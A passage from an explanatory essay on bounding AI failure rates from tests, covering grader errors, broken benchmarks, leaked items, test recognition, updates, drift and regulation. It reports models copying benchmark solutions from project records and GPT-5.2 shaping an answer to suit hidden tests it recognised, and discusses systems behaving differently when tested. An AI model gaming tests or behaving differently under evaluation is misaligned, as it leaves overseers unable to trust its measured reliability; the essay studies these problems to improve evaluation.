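To estimate $a$, the reviewer can give the grader answers that are known to be wrong. If the grader passes 20 out of 100, the 95 per cent upper bound on $a$ is about 28 per cent, which raises the bound on the failure rate to just over 0.4 per cent. The confidence level also falls to 90 per cent, because either of the two bounds may be too low. The errors in these answers have to resemble real ones. Bie and colleagues' grader, for example, passes every response that gives the right sum and then changes it. For errors of that kind, $a$ is 1 and the bound cannot be corrected.

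Recent audits suggest that a fifth is not a pessimistic figure. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software repairs, graded by tests that the projects' developers wrote. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reported that patches, or proposed code changes, can pass all these tests and still be wrong. In the March preprint *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used language models to write stronger tests and ran them on patches from 30 leading systems. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, or 19.8 per cent. In one task, a program had to hand a password to another program that accepts only text. The original test tried only a text password, so it passed 25 patches that break when the password is a number.

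The 19.8 per cent is a share of passes, but the correction requires a share of failures. Thirty systems each attempted 500 tasks, and the original tests failed 3,959 of the 15,000 attempts. If the new tests are right, there were 6,143 failures, and the original tests missed 36 per cent of them. For the top system, whose score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent, they missed 44 per cent. Some of the new tests may reject correct patches. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this by checking the tests against alternative correct solutions, but they used a vote of three language models to decide which solutions were correct.

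Graders can also reject correct solutions. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Most of the flawed tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions, for example because the solution lacked a function whose name the task never mentioned. Such mistakes leave an upper bound on the failure rate valid but make it higher than necessary.

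OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July after estimating that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review led by AI agents found that 4.1 per cent of the tasks had tests that let incomplete repairs pass, while a panel of engineers found 9.4 per cent. Two careful reviews of the same tasks differed by more than a factor of two, so a reviewer should be wary of any precise value for $a$.

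Expert authors also make mistakes. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that professional mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the corrected version of 12 June addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. An error in the answer key usually makes a correct answer count as wrong, but it also gives credit to a model that makes the same mistake as the author.

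### Grading without an answer key

Answer keys are expensive, so evaluators often ask another model to judge the answers or rely on the system's own confidence. *The Verification Tax*, an April preprint (Wang, 2026), argues that no such method can work in the worst case. The argument is about calibration error, the average gap between a system's stated confidence and its accuracy. A system that is 90 per cent sure of its answers but right only 60 per cent of the time has a gap of 30 percentage points.

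Wang compares two situations with the same questions, system answers and stated confidence but different correct answers. The system is perfectly calibrated in one and badly calibrated in the other. An evaluator who never sees a correct answer must give the same estimate of calibration error in both, so at least one estimate is off by at least half the difference between the true values. Wang puts this lower limit at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. As written, the second situation would need an accuracy above 100 per cent. Assuming instead that a highly confident system is always wrong fixes this and reduces the limit only slightly.

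The same reasoning applies to the failure rate. If nothing is known about the correct answers, the same set of answers is consistent with a failure rate of either 0 or 100 per cent. But Wang extends the result to any model used as a judge, however capable, which goes too far because a capable judge can work out the correct answer. A calculator, for example, can grade sums exactly without an answer key. The reviewer should ask whether the judge can solve the tasks or check the answers, and test it on items whose answers people have established.

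### Leaked test items

The zero-failure bound assumes that the developer finished the system before the tester drew the items. Public benchmarks often violate this assumption. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. It then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task in the benchmark for 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original repair or details of the problem's wording for some tasks.

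Models can also find answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

A reviewer can discard the items that the model is suspected of having seen and recompute the bound. If 300 of the 1,000 prompts are discarded and the model makes no errors on the remaining 700, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.43 per cent. But a failed attempt to extract an item from a model doesn't show that the model has never seen it. It is safer to draw new items after the developer has frozen the system. This is easy for an adder, because a program can generate pairs of numbers at random. An adder that has memorised a million sums will recognise about one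 in 100 of the new pairs. If all pairs are equally likely in use, it will recognise the same share there, so the bound remains valid. Software repair tasks can't be sampled this way, so somebody has to write new ones.

### Systems that recognise a test

A system may also behave differently because it can tell it is being tested. OpenAI published part of GPT-5.2's written reasoning on one SWE-bench task. The model recalled a parameter from a later version of the software, decided to add it although the task did not explicitly ask for it, and wrote that "Hidden tests will check new behavior." It was shaping its answer to suit tests it couldn't see, and those tests did require the parameter. One excerpt doesn't show how often this happens, or how the model would have behaved with a real user.

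If a system recognises every test, a clean result puts no limit on its failure rate in use. This is an extreme case of Srivastava's triggers, in which every input in use is a trigger and no test input is. When recognition is only partial, the limit depends on the total variation distance $\eta$ between everything the system sees in the test, including files and tools, and everything it sees in use. If the system is otherwise the same, its failure rates in the test and in use differ by at most $\eta$.

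A reviewer can look for such differences by training a classifier to tell test sessions from real ones. If the classifier is right 60 per cent of the time on an even mixture, $\eta$ is at least 0.2, and the test alone can't support any bound below 20 per cent. A classifier that does no better than chance gives only weak reassurance, because the system may respond to a difference that the classifier misses. A more reliable method is to grade a random sample of the answers the system has already given to users, since there is then no separate test to recognise. This works only after release, and any failures it finds will already have affected users.

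### Updates to the system

A certificate applies to one version of a system, including its prompt, tools and settings as well as its weights. After any change, the developer needs to test again or show that the change makes little difference. When grading is expensive, the developer can run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 fresh inputs and compare their answers, without knowing the right ones. If the answers never differ, the two versions disagree on at most 0.3 per cent of inputs, with 95 per cent confidence. Adding this to the old version's failure bound of 0.3 per cent limits the new version's failure rate to 0.6 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence. The method works better for arithmetic than for free text, in which two good answers rarely match.

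Repeated testing makes it more likely that an inadequate version will pass. A version whose failure rate is just above 0.3 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 1,000 prompts without a failure. If a developer submits 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. To keep the overall chance at 5 per cent, the reviewer can allow each version a 0.25 per cent chance of passing wrongly. Zero failures on 1,000 prompts then supports an upper bound of 0.6 per cent on the failure rate.

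### A change in what users send

Cascade, the adder that mishandles long carries, fails on 0.45 per cent of random pairs but on a fifth of the accounts office's sums. Some pairs must therefore be at least 44 times as common in the office as in the test. The density-ratio method would turn a 0.3 per cent bound for the test into a bound of at least 13 per cent for the office, and someone would still have to justify the ratio.

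The reviewer can detect this kind of change by sorting a sample of real inputs into the 18 addition tasks and comparing the proportions with the sampler's. If they differ, the reviewer can draw a new test from the office's records. A test of 14 random sums from the office has a 95 per cent chance of exposing Cascade, while a test of uniformly random pairs needs 665 to have the same chance.

User behaviour can also drift slowly. Wang proposes that a verification expire after a time equal to the tolerated change divided by the rate of drift. Suppose a certificate bounds the failure rate at 0.3 per cent, the customer can accept 1 per cent, and the rate rises by at most 0.1 percentage points a month. The certificate then lasts seven months. Someone has to estimate the rate of drift from monitoring, and a sudden change would make the expiry date meaningless.

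### A decision that depends on something else

A test can also use suitable inputs but measure the wrong thing. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (Mansouri and Arai, preprint, May 2026) defines a benchmark as complete for a decision if any two candidates with the same results warrant the same decision. If Cascade and a perfect adder both get full marks, but only the perfect adder is fit for the office, the benchmark is incomplete for the office's choice.

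They tested the idea in a simulation where the benchmark measures only some of each candidate's properties. They used conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from past prediction errors. The intervals contained the true value 94.98 per cent of the time for the measured property, but only 10.07 per cent of the time for an unmeasured one that the decision depended on. When they set the widths using data on the unmeasured property, the latter figure rose to 94.42 per cent.

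The intervals also achieved 94.91 per cent coverage when Mansouri and Arai widened them by $Rg$, where $g$ is the size of the part of the unmeasured property that the benchmark doesn't reflect and $R$ is how far candidates with the same results can differ. They knew both numbers because they had built the simulation, but a real evaluator would need a structural assumption to get them. The 10 per cent figure depends on the geometry they chose, so it shows that a valid interval can fail badly on another property but not how badly real benchmarks fail. The simulation did not involve language models.

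Their results on real data come from chemistry and materials science. In Tox21, a collection of toxicity tests on chemical compounds, they tried to predict the result of one test from seven others. In 97.9 per cent of the groups of compounds with identical results on those seven, the result of the eighth test varied. A policy of measuring whatever the benchmark left undecided reduced false decisions from 1.19 to 0.027 per cent. But it sent more than 99 per cent of the compounds for the eighth test, so the improvement came almost entirely from measuring that result directly.

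### Certified failure rates in regulation

In their April 2026 preprint *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl propose using certified failure rates to enforce AI regulation. An authority sets an acceptable failure probability $\delta$ and the range of inputs it applies to. The developer then has to show that the system's failure probability over that range is below $\delta$. This division of roles is the strongest part of the proposal because it stops developers from choosing a threshold to fit their results.

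The developer would use two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA applies random disturbances to one input and records, for each disturbance, the highest confidence the system gives to any wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often a disturbance would cause an error. gRoMA averages the results over many inputs and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

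Levy and Perl illustrate this with the camera of an automatic emergency braking system. They borrow a limit of 10<sup>-9</sup> failures per hour from aviation and divide it among glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, according to how often each occurs. They call the case a proof of concept, and it contains no measured failure rate.

It is doubtful that anyone could test enough images. At 99 per cent confidence, a Hoeffding margin of 10<sup>-9</sup> needs $\ln(100)/(2 \times 10^{-18})$, or about 2.3 × 10<sup>18</sup>, images. At a million images a second, that would take about 73,000 years. The zero-failure bound would need about 4.6 billion independent trials without an error. gRoMA also starts from images that the system classifies correctly, so it does not count pedestrians that the system misses even without a disturbance. Its failure rate is per disturbed image, while the limit is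 per hour of driving.

Levy and Perl acknowledge that when they simulate typing errors, a language model's scores often fail RoMA's bell-curve check even after transformation, so the formal guarantee no longer holds. The estimates can still be accurate. In a comparison with exhaustive counts, RoMA gave 94.44 and 93.94 per cent where the true values were 94.61 and 93.84. For certification, they suggest changing the permitted disturbances until the scores pass the check, for example by swapping words for others with similar meanings. The certificate might then cover changes that suit the method rather than those users make. The Clopper-Pearson bound does not require a bell curve, so a regulator could use it to certify a failure rate for a stated distribution of prompts, though not a rate anywhere near as low as 10<sup>-9</sup>.

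Levy and Perl argue that no major framework defines acceptable risk in numbers. The articles they cite from the European Union's AI Act largely support this. The eighth paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 9* requires developers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to their purpose, but it gives no figure. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 15* adds that the instructions for use must declare the system's accuracy and how the developer measured it. Neither provision mentions an upper bound or a confidence level, so a plain accuracy score might be enough.

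These duties do not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for those in Annex I. It is also unclear whether they would ever apply directly to a car's brakes. The Act's full title, in AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), lists EU vehicle regulations among the laws it amends, so braking systems may come under those instead.

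### Wording the addition certificate

Suppose an adder has passed 1,000 uniformly random pairs and the reviewer has found none of the problems above. A complete statement could read:

> With 95 per cent confidence, Adder 2.3, with its default settings and a new session for each sum, gives a wrong final answer to at most 0.30 per cent of additions of two whole numbers from 0 to 9999, if all 100 million ordered pairs are equally likely. We drew 1,000 pairs independently on 1 October 2026, after freezing this version, and found no errors. The bound assumes that our grader, which recalculates every sum and checks the final answer, made no mistakes, and that the adder behaves in use as it did in the test. The bound applies to the average error rate, not to the error rate on any particular pair or kind of sum. This statement expires on 1 April 2027, or earlier if the version, the settings or the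 mix of sums changes.

The expiry date is a judgement about how soon the mix of sums might change. A marketing department might prefer this version:

> Tests prove with 95 per cent certainty that our adder is 100 per cent accurate at four-digit addition, so customers can trust every sum from now on.

| Phrase | Correction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Tests prove" | "A test of 1,000 random pairs supports a bound" | The test left out more than 99.99 per cent of the domain. |
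| "with 95 per cent certainty" | "at a confidence level of 95 per cent" | The figure describes how often the method gives a valid bound, not the probability that this adder is good. |
| "our adder" | "Adder 2.3, with its default settings" | Another version could behave differently. |
| "is 100 per cent accurate" | "is wrong at most 0.30 per cent of the time" | A clean result is compatible with about 299,000 failing pairs. |
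| "at four-digit addition" | "on uniformly random pairs from 0 to 9999" | The domain includes shorter numbers, and another mix of sums could have a higher failure rate. |
| "customers can trust every sum" | "the bound limits the average error only" | The adder could fail every time on a rare kind of sum. |
| "from now on" | "until 1 April 2027, or until the version, settings or mix of sums changes" | The test says nothing about later versions or other uses. |
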